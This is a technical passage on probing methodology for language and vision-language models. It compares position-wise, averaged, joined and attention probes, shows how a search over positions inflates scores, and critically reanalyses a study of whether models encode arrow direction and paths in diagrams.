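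*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which may fill only a small part of a long prompt. One of the probes takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single token with an unusually high score has less effect.

The direction *w* also has to suit the tokens it scores. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. Across three models, this lowered the AUC by 0.051 to 0.101 for truthfulness and 0.043 to 0.078 for sentiment, compared with scoring only the last token. Hidden states at earlier tokens can have different averages and spreads, so a score that is unusually high at the last token may be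 ordinary elsewhere. Averaging the hidden states and refitting the direction on the averages changed the AUC by −0.016 to +0.015. Sadeghi and Becker note that they did not test directions fitted on all the tokens, so their result does not show that the maximum is a bad rule in general.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses another kind of maximum. It takes the highest value in each dimension of the hidden state across all tokens, so different dimensions may take their values from different tokens. This method did best on social and governance content, while the last token did best on environmental content, the easiest of the three.

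### Joined hidden states

Joining the hidden states end to end gives one long vector. A linear probe on it has separate weights for every position:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\cdot h_t+b$$

This probe can add up evidence that takes a different form at each position, which an average cannot do. But the positions have to line up across inputs, and the probe needs a weight for every hidden-state entry at every position. With 576 patches and 4,096 entries per hidden state, that is almost 2.4 million weights, so the probe may overfit and do badly on new images even if the layer contains the information.

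A linear probe on joined states still can't make comparisons. Suppose the property is whether two nodes have the same colour, each node is red or blue, and a separate patch encodes each node's colour. No weighted sum gets all four combinations right. A non-linear probe can, but then the probe is making a comparison that the network may never have made.

Wu and Wei's experiments give some idea of how much data a larger probe needs, although their large probe joins layers, not positions. In a model with seven billion parameters, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for a probe on the last token in one layer. On true and false statements, the small probe did better with few labels at all seven model sizes. The large probe first did better at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the other four. The large probe also reads every token and keeps the highest smoothed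 score, so joining layers is not the only difference between the two.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each position:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}\exp(q\cdot h_u)},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t)+b$$

The vector *q* determines how much weight each position gets, and *v* determines what the probe measures there. If *q* is zero, every position has the same weight and the probe takes a plain average. The version by EleutherAI, a research group, adds a learned bias toward early or late positions. With an extreme bias toward late positions, the probe uses only the last token. Many attention probes have several heads, parallel copies of *q* and *v* whose outputs are added together.

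Training fixes *q* and *v* before the researcher sees the test labels. The position weights differ between test inputs but depend only on the hidden states, so the researcher is scoring a single classifier on the test set. On 200 yes-or-no examples with no signal, its accuracy averages 50% however many positions there are. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the number of heads and the random starting values on separate data.

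Learned weights also make the probe more powerful. An attention probe can combine information from different positions itself, which the network's own attention layers normally do. It could detect the word "not" anywhere in a sentence even if each hidden state encoded only its own word. It may also memorise training examples better than a fixed-position probe, since it can pick out the one token that identifies an example. Control results for a linear probe therefore do not apply to an attention probe, and the researcher has to run the same attention probe on the control task and on an untrained network.

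Attention probes do not always score higher, despite their extra power. In EleutherAI's tests on two small language models, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat probes on the average over positions, but those with one head had mixed results. On one group of datasets, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though they can imitate them. The learned weights can also show what a probe relies on. On a set of short biographies, the attention probe gave high weight to gender-related words.

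In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), attention probes had higher test accuracy than probes on the average hidden state in three models. The probes on the average scored 88.3%, 73.2% and 88.8%. Their training accuracies were less than one point higher, so overfitting does not explain why they did worse.

### Learned weights need more labels

Wu and Wei also compared using only the last token with combining the last 64 positions through learned weights, both in a single layer. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on true and false statements and averaged each result over three runs.

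| Model size | Last token's lead in AUC with 100 labels | Labels at which learned weights take the lead | Learned weights' lead in AUC with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.028 | 3,162 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 0.057 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 32 billion | 0.065 | 316 | 0.025 |

100 labels are probably too few to learn which positions to weight. A probing study with a few hundred examples could therefore get a lower score from an attention probe than from a well-chosen fixed position. In the largest model, learned weights needed the fewest labels to take the lead but gained the least, and their lead shrank to 0.008 with a million labels. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, so it is unclear how much of the advantage with more labels comes from the probe itself gathering information.

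### Two probes on the same reasoning traces

Boppana and colleagues report the largest difference between the two approaches. They trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to predict which of four answers the model would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe reached 87.98%, a linear probe 31.85%, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.24%, each at its best layer, where chance was about 28%.

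For these figures, Boppana and colleagues averaged accuracy over all positions in each question's trace, then averaged over questions. At each position, the linear probe takes one hidden state as input, while the attention probe takes every hidden state up to that point.

The 31.85% is therefore not a best-position score. If the linear probe were right 95% of the time on one token in 20 and at chance on the rest, it would score about 31%. The result shows that this probe can rarely decode the answer from an arbitrary token, but a few tokens in each trace could still encode it clearly.

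The linear probe was also at a disadvantage because Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear one. These settings matter a great deal, since a learning rate 100 times lower reduced the attention probe's accuracy to 25.5%. A third comparison, with a linear probe on the average of the same tokens, would have separated the benefit of seeing many tokens from the benefit of learning how to weight them.

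Selection can explain only a small part of the 56-point gap between the two probes. The 87.98% is the highest test score across nine combinations of settings and about 60 layers. With 528 test questions, such a search inflates the score by at most eight points on average, according to the upper limit derived earlier, which holds whether or not the scores are correlated.

Boppana and colleagues conclude from the random-label result that the attention probe reads out existing information and does no separate computation. But a score near chance was almost guaranteed, as with the random image labels discussed earlier, so the result can't establish this. Their comparison of layers is better evidence. The same kind of probe could not decode the answer from layers before about layer 20, although those layers process the same text. The later layers must at least have made the answer much easier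 to extract.

### Keeping the whole map

A combined score does not show how information is spread over a layer, so the researcher needs to measure the accuracy at every position and decide how to summarise it. The next table compares four hypothetical layers, each with 576 positions, tested on 200 yes-or-no examples with independent errors. The last column uses the calibrated cutoff of about 64% for a search of this size.

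| True accuracies in the layer | Mean over positions | Standard deviation over positions | Expected highest score | Positions above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 60.9% | Almost always none |
| One at 95%, the rest at 50% | 50.1% | 4.0 points | 95% | 1 |
| 60 at 70%, the rest at 50% | 52.1% | 7.0 points | 77.5% | About 59 |
| All at 55% | 55.0% | 3.5 points | 65.8% | About 5 |

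In the second layer, a probe on one patch identifies the property almost perfectly, but the mean rises by less than a tenth of a point and the standard deviation barely changes. The maximum comes from that patch and, at 95%, is far above what chance would produce. In the fourth layer, the mean is the most informative summary because every position has a weak signal, but few show it clearly on their own.

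The standard deviation includes random error as well as real differences between positions. If the errors are independent, the random part is about 3.5 points here. Since variances add, the real spread in the third layer is √(7.0² − 3.5²), or about 6 points.

Hannan and colleagues found that their probes in Molmo predicted the number of objects in an image with high accuracy on average, and inferred that virtually all positions contain this information. Whether this follows depends on how high the mean is. If the mean is *m* and chance is *c*, the share of positions at chance can be at most

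$$\frac{1-m}{1-c}$$

If chance accuracy is 10%, up to 6% of positions can be at chance when the mean accuracy over positions is 95%, and up to a third can be when the mean is 70%.

A second experiment seems to conflict with the probe results. When Hannan and colleagues removed a random half of the image tokens, the model's accuracy at counting objects fell by half, and when they removed three quarters, it was close to zero. They suggest that most tokens contain the count but the model attends only to certain ones. A simpler possibility is that the model had less of the image to count from, because they removed the tokens before the language model processed them. The probes read hidden states that the model had computed from the whole image.

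The share of positions above a calibrated cutoff shows how widespread the detectable information is. This share also depends on the size of the test set, because a larger set lowers the cutoff. In the fourth layer of the table, about 1% of positions pass with 200 examples, but about three quarters would pass with 2,000. Shares are therefore comparable only between layers tested on the same number of examples.

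A full heatmap of layers and positions avoids these choices and can reveal problems that aren't visible in a single number. Boppana and colleagues report 71.81% accuracy at the best layer for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but their heatmap shows that the probes failed at the vast majority of layers. They suspect the cause is unstable training rather than missing information. Heatmaps of free text still need careful reading. Theirs places tokens by their relative position in the trace, so the column for "halfway through" mixes tokens with very different roles.

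### Choosing a score for a claim

| Claim | Suitable score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable at a named position | Accuracy at that position | Fix the position before seeing the scores |
| At least one position in the layer encodes the property | Best position, chosen and scored on separate data | Use enough selection data to find a rare position |
| The layer as a whole contains the property | Attention probe, or a probe on joined states | Run the same probe on a control task and an untrained network |
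| A typical position encodes the property | Mean and spread of position-wise accuracy | Show the map, since a few strong positions can hide in the mean |
| The information is widespread | Share of positions above a calibrated cutoff | Keep the test size the same across layers |
| A detector can flag new inputs | Average or highest token score on new data | Test on inputs of realistic and varied length |

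## A diagram-reading study that reported best-position accuracy

Vision-language models can usually name the colour of a node in a diagram, but they often fail to tell which way an arrow points. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether the models' hidden states lack this information or the models fail to use it. They concluded that a linear probe can read out information about both nodes and edges from the hidden states, even for questions that the models answer at about chance level. For image positions, they scored each layer by the mean of maxima and set the threshold at one divided by the number of labels, so a layer could pass by luck alone. Their evidence is strong for nodes but much weaker for some relations between nodes.

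The calculations that follow are illustrations based on the study's design, not a reanalysis of its data.

### Diagrams, labels and models

Yoshida and colleagues generated diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows. Each node has a letter, a colour and a shape, and each edge has a colour and a line style. The study covers 11 properties, most of which concern node A or the edge between nodes A and B. They used Qwen3-VL 8B as the main model and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA1.5 7B and Gemma3-4B-IT. The last column of the table shows how often Qwen3-VL gave the right answer when asked directly.

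| Property | Labels | Threshold | Test images per layout | Qwen3-VL's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 8 | 12.5% | 800 | 95.5% |
| Shape of node A | 5 | 20% | 500 | 78.4% |
| Arrows into node A | 5 | 20% | 500 | 53.7% |
| Arrows out of node A | 5 | 20% | 500 | 40.6% |
| Colour of edge AB | 8 | 12.5% | 800 | 80.6% |
| Line style of edge AB | 2 | 50% | 200 | 85.7% |
| Whether edge AB exists | 2 | 50% | 200 | 81.2% |
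| Direction of edge AB | 2 | 50% | 200 | 53.9% |
| Whether a path leads from A to B (multi-hop path) | 2 | 50% | 200 | 55.9% |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 5 | 20% | 500 | 78.7% |
| Number of edges | 5 | 20% | 500 | 83.8% |

The training diagrams have randomly placed nodes. Each test subset has 100 images per label and a single fixed layout, so that a given patch shows the same part of the diagram in every image. The same group's Japanese conference paper, *大規模視覚言語モデル内部におけるダイアグラムの表現形成過程* (吉田, 工藤 and colleagues, 2026), specifies ten test layouts.

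For image patches, the researchers trained one linear probe per layer and used it at every position. For the words of the question, they trained a separate probe for each layer and token. They used a tenth of the training data to choose the batch size, learning rate and best training epoch, so the test images did not affect the probes' weights, but they did determine which patch counted as the best one.

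### What the score would be without any information

Suppose the probes guess an arrow's direction at random, independently at each of the 576 patches in LLaVA1.5's image grid. The best patch in each layout would have an expected accuracy of about 61%. Averaging over ten layouts would not lower this figure, and the mean would have a standard error of only 0.4 points. If the errors at every pair of patches had a correlation of 0.9, the mean would still be about 53%.

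The score that guessing would produce depends on how the study combined results across patches and layouts. Some text copies of the study print "max" in three formulas where the prose describes a mean. This is most likely a conversion error, and the Japanese paper prints "mean" in its formula for the score. Taking the maximum over layouts as well as patches would give guessing a score of about 63%. The Japanese paper, read literally, averages each patch over the layouts and then plots the best patch, which would lower the score for guessing to about 53%. But that order would hide much of the information about node A, which is in a different place in each layout, so the main study more plausibly took the best patch in each layout and then averaged those scores.

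### How the "absent" label changes guessing

The "absent" label, which was meant to stop probes from predicting the colour of whatever node was in the patch, makes the threshold harder to pass.

A short calculation shows why this shortcut worked. Suppose a patch shows a red node and the probe can't identify which node it is. In a random layout, the node is A one time in five, and otherwise A's colour is unrelated to the colour in the patch. The probability that A is red is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8, or 30%, compared with 10% for each other colour. "Red" is therefore the best answer, and it is always right in a test layout where that patch always shows A. When half of the training diagrams lack node A, the probability of "red" falls to about 15%, while that of "absent" is about 50%. The probe then answers "absent" unless it can also identify the node.

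The protection is weaker when there are fewer labels. Suppose the hidden state gives a probability *s* that the target is present but reveals nothing about its label. Each of the *K* real labels then has a probability of *s*/*K*, and "absent" has a probability of 1 − *s*. The probe chooses a real label when

$$\frac{s}{K} > 1-s,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s > \frac{K}{K+1}$$

With eight colours, the probe starts guessing colours only when it assigns at least 89% probability to the target being present. With two directions, the threshold is 67%. The two-label properties also have the smallest test sets, so their scores vary more by chance.

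The "absent" label lowers the score, while taking the maximum raises it. The next table shows the expected best score if 576 independent patches have no information about the real label and the prediction at each patch is "absent" for the same share of test images.

| Share of "absent" answers | Best score, two labels (threshold 50%) | Best score, eight labels (threshold 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 16% |
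| 10% | 56% | 15% |
| 20% | 51% | 13% |
| 50% | 35% | 9% |

The two effects roughly cancel when the probe answers "absent" on a fifth to a quarter of the images. Below that share, a layer without information will usually pass the threshold, and well above it, even a layer with a weak signal may fail. Without the share of "absent" answers at each position, readers can't tell which case applies to a score near the threshold.

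### Node colour and shape

Luck is unlikely to explain the node results, because the accurate patches move with the node. When node A was at the bottom right, the patches with high accuracy for its colour were mainly in that part of the image, and they covered a larger area in later layers. The pattern was similar with larger nodes and thicker edges. It was also similar with seven nodes instead of five, although fewer patches passed the threshold. LLaVA1.5, which had more accurate background patches, was the exception.

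Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these patches. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, they replaced the hidden state of every patch that passed the threshold with the average of the other patches in the same image, before the language model received it. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen patches. For node colour, replacing 19% of patches reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 91.4% to 11.7%, about chance level, compared with 83.4% in the control. For node shape, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 20.4%, compared with 73.6% in the control.

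Patches that passed only by chance could not easily produce such a difference. They would be a random sample, like the control patches, so replacing either set would do about the same damage.

The experiment shows that the model depends on these patches, but it does not isolate the signal that the probe uses. Replacing a whole hidden state removes everything in it, including the node's letter, so the effect resembles painting over node A in the picture. Most of the random control patches would have shown something other than node A. Replacing the patches around another node would be a closer control, and removing only the directions that the probe uses would test whether the model depends on the linear signal.

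### Choosing patches to replace with the same threshold

The researchers therefore also used the chance threshold to decide which patches to replace. This makes the interventions hard to compare across properties. In the first version, they replaced 90% of Qwen3-VL's patches for the number of nodes labelled A, but only 0.6% for edge direction. An intervention on so few patches may have little effect even if the model uses the information.

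When most patches pass, the intended and random replacements become nearly identical. Replacing the 90% of patches that passed for the node count reduced accuracy from 40.3% to 25.7%, while random replacement reduced it to 31.8%. In LLaVA1.5, 94% of patches passed for the number of arrows into node A, and replacing them raised accuracy from 34.0% to 71.2%. The replacement was the average of the few remaining patches in the same image, so it could still carry information about that image.

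Every patch passed the threshold for the number of edges. This left no patches to average, so the researchers had to exclude this property. A threshold that selects every patch can't show where the information is most concentrated, even if the information is real.

The current version, from November 2026, instead uses an average over the whole dataset and intervenes at several layers of both the image encoder and the language model. With these changes, the odd result for LLaVA1.5 disappeared. Replacing the patches taken to be arrows into node A gave results within 1.4 points of those from replacing random patches.

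For the number of edges, the current version replaces the half of the patches with the highest probe accuracy. In the last of the three image-encoder layers tested, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 50.4% after this replacement and 72.1% after a random half was replaced. At five of the six layers, accuracy was 14.9 to 21.7 points lower after replacing the high-accuracy half than after replacing a random half. At the final layer of the language model, it was 0.1 points higher, which is unsurprising because image positions can barely influence the answer that late.

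Ranking the patches avoids the threshold problem and gives good evidence that the most accurate patches matter more. But these patches may simply show more of the edges, so the limitation of the node experiment applies here too.

### Edge direction and multi-hop paths

The image results for edge direction and multi-hop paths are the most vulnerable to selection optimism because both properties have two labels and the smallest test sets. In the synthetic diagrams, the scores for relations between nodes stayed near the threshold throughout the image encoder, in a range where a weak signal is hard to distinguish from a maximum that is high by chance.

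A score near the threshold is more useful as evidence against a strong signal. The mean of maxima tends to be too high, so if the best patches reach only about 50%, probably no single patch lets the probe predict the direction reliably. The first version of the study drew this conclusion and stated that edge relations become linearly decodable only in the text tokens. The "absent" label leaves some doubt, because a patch may contain some information about the direction even if the probe scores badly by often predicting "absent".

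The share of patches that passed in the first version also suggests that "absent" answers were common. If the probes had guessed freely between two directions, about 47% of patches would have passed in each layout. The actual shares were 0.6% in Qwen3-VL, 1.6% in Qwen2.5-VL, 0.4% in Gemma3 and zero in LLaVA1.5. Probably far fewer patches had a realistic chance of passing than the size of the image suggests, so the 61% calculated for free guessing is too high for edge direction.

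The shares for multi-hop paths were different, at 9%, 28%, 11% and 65% in the same order of models. Many patches may reveal that the nodes in question are present, so that the probe no longer outputs "absent" and predicts at random whether a path exists. About half of such patches would pass by chance. The 9% in Qwen3-VL is about half its share for node colour, which fits this explanation, but the other three models don't show the same ratio.

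If diagrams with a path from A to B tend to have more edges, a probe could also predict whether there is a path from the number of edges, which can be read from nearly every patch. The accuracy of a classifier given only the number of edges would show how much this cue helps.

The text tokens provide better evidence for edge direction. Accuracy rose sharply at the tokens that name the relevant nodes, and in the synthetic diagrams it stayed high through the final layer. Chance would not produce high accuracy at these same tokens across many layers. The search was also smaller, and each token has the same role in every layout, so a researcher can average over all 2,000 test images before comparing tokens. If the probes guessed independently at each of 20 tokens in 36 layers, the highest of the 720 accuracies would then average only about 53.5%. An accuracy well above that would be hard to attribute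 to the search.

The interventions add little for either property. In the first version, Qwen3-VL answered 49.3% of the questions about direction correctly before the replacement and 48.8% after it. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a model that is already guessing has almost no accuracy to lose. They say the same about whether an edge exists, but the explanation fits less well there, because Qwen3-VL answered 69.6% of those questions correctly before the replacement. Its accuracy afterward was 69.4%, so the few patches that passed were apparently not essential to its answers.

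One early result suggested that the patches that passed had a causal role in paths. Replacing them in Qwen2.5-VL reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 51.0%, while replacing random patches raised it to 69.5%. The current version, which uses a different replacement and additional layers, reports little or no effect on paths in any of the four models.

### Flowcharts in which every property passed

To check whether the findings extend beyond synthetic diagrams, Yoshida and colleagues adapted flowcharts from FlowVQA, an existing set of questions about flowcharts. They tested ten properties on Qwen3-VL, leaving out node shape. All ten, including edge direction and paths, passed the threshold in the image encoder. However, the flowchart test was easier to pass by luck than the synthetic one, so this result is not necessarily stronger evidence.

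For properties of a node or a pair of nodes, the researchers used ten flowcharts for training and one for testing. They edited the relevant node or edge to produce each label and made 100 images per label by varying colours and line styles. With only one test layout, the mean of maxima is a single maximum. Two hundred images may be enough to show that a property is decodable in that flowchart, but they are all versions of it, so they provide little evidence about flowcharts in general.

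The counting properties have a more serious problem. Their labels are 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the test set has one flowchart for each label, so all 100 images of a flowchart have the same correct answer. If the probe at a given patch also gives the same answer for all 100 images of each flowchart, the 400 test images amount to four independent examples.

Suppose the probe picks one of the four labels at random for each flowchart. The number of flowcharts it gets right then follows a binomial distribution with four trials and a success probability of 1/4. To exceed the 25% threshold, it has to get at least two right, which happens with probability

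$$1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^4-4\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\left(\tfrac34\right)^3\approx 0.26$$

About 26% of patches would pass, and one in 256 would score 100%. With 576 independent patches, the chance that at least one would score 100% is about 90%. This is an extreme case, because real hidden states vary somewhat with the colours and line styles. But it shows that even a perfect best-position score would be weak evidence here.

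The researchers also rendered the flowcharts without resizing them, which produced higher-resolution images with more patches to search. As calculated earlier, having more patches only slightly raises the maximum accuracy expected by chance. Differences in image size could matter more, because if a flowchart with ten nodes is taller than one with seven, a probe could estimate the node count from information about the image's size.

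The probe may also have had a shortcut for edges. Yoshida and colleagues describe the test layout as fixed, but Mermaid, which they used to draw the flowcharts, normally places nodes automatically according to their connections. If reversing or deleting an edge moved a node, the probe could infer the label from the node's location without detecting an arrowhead. This would explain why edge relations were decodable in the image encoder for flowcharts but mostly not for synthetic diagrams. Comparing node coordinates across labels would show whether the nodes moved. Yoshida and colleagues suggest other causes, including the flowcharts' more complex text, higher resolution and more varied layouts.

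Results also differed at the text tokens, where accuracy for the direction and existence of an edge was high only in intermediate layers of the language model.

### Fine-tuning and other evidence for unused information

The best evidence that the image encoder's output contains edge direction comes from fine-tuning rather than a probe. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 4,900 questions about new synthetic diagrams, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. They updated only the language model in one version and both the language model and the image encoder in the other.

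| Property | Before | Language model tuned | Both parts tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows into node A | 53.7% | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| Arrows out of node A | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Direction of edge AB | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Multi-hop path | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

Tuning only the language model raised accuracy on edge direction by 17 points. The unchanged image encoder was the model's only source of information about the arrow, so its output must have contained some about the direction. This supports the claim that the original model failed to use information it had. It does not show that a single patch contained the direction in a linear form, because the tuned language model could combine many patches over many layers.

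The evidence is weaker for paths. Tuning only the language model added 3.2 points, while tuning both parts added 12.1. The original encoder may have represented paths poorly, or the language model may have needed more training to follow a chain of edges.

The probing results hardly changed after fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues see this as a sign that the model learned to use existing signals instead of acquiring new ones, though they note that linear probes may have missed the changes. Taking the maximum over token positions could also have hidden small changes.

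The training data may help explain why the original models fail to use the signal. Yoshida and colleagues searched the text of LLaVA1.5's training data for descriptions of where an arrow points. They found 161 among 558,128 pretraining samples and 646 among 665,298 instruction-tuning samples. They did not examine the images or the other models' training data.

Other studies support the general idea that models leave visual information unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed two models for the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs. They estimated that the hidden states contained evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. They used validation data to choose how to combine the patches, then scored the final probe once on separate test data, so selection should not have inflated the score.

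Veikherman and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by the probe. Let *u* be the share of the model's errors where the probe detects no evidence, and *v* the same share after adding noise to the object. They assumed that the probe detects no evidence at least as often when evidence is missing as in the noisy images. The share of errors with unused evidence is then at least 1 − *u*/*v*, which is 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Increasing the models' attention to the relevant object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. These results concern properties of single objects, so they support the node findings more than the edge findings.

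*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* studies charts, which are closer to diagrams, and reports that the coordinates of plotted points can be decoded from the visual encoder even when the model answers incorrectly.

Work on arrows gives more reason for caution. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, may not represent the presence and direction of arrows well enough for classification. Probes on the encoder's features did substantially better after the researchers trained it on diagrams designed without textual and positional shortcuts. An earlier Japanese study by Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, *ダイアグラム理解に向けた大規模視覚言語モデルの内部表現の分析*, found that about ten dimensions were enough to hold the colour or existence of an edge, but not its direction.

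### Reanalyses that could settle the open cases

The quickest check for the synthetic diagrams is to shuffle the test labels within each layout and recompute the mean of maxima. This faster version of the permutation test needs only the probes' saved predictions, and it is valid because the training and test diagrams are separate random samples. If the real score for edge direction or paths is higher than 95% of the shuffled scores, luck in the search probably doesn't explain it.

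To estimate how accurate the best patches are, the researcher could choose a patch on half of each layout's images and score it on the other half. For two-label properties, each half has only 100 images, so the search may miss a weak signal. More images per layout would help, and they are easy to generate. For text tokens, the researcher could fix the position in advance, for example at the word that names the second node. With 2,000 independent test images, an accuracy of about 52% would then be significant at the 5% level.

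The researcher needs new data to study the flowchart counts, because four test flowcharts are too few for any analysis. Even with ten flowcharts per label, the highest accuracy among 576 independent sets of guesses would average about 48%, so the researcher would still need to calibrate the threshold. The researcher should also test how well image size alone predicts the count.

The fine-tuned model is better for testing whether edge direction plays a causal role. The version in which only the language model was tuned answers 70.8% of the direction questions correctly, so its accuracy has room to fall. Its image encoder is unchanged, so a researcher could use the existing probes to select patches or activation directions on one set of images and remove them on another. If accuracy fell more than with a matched control, that would show that the tuned model uses them, but not that the original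 model did.
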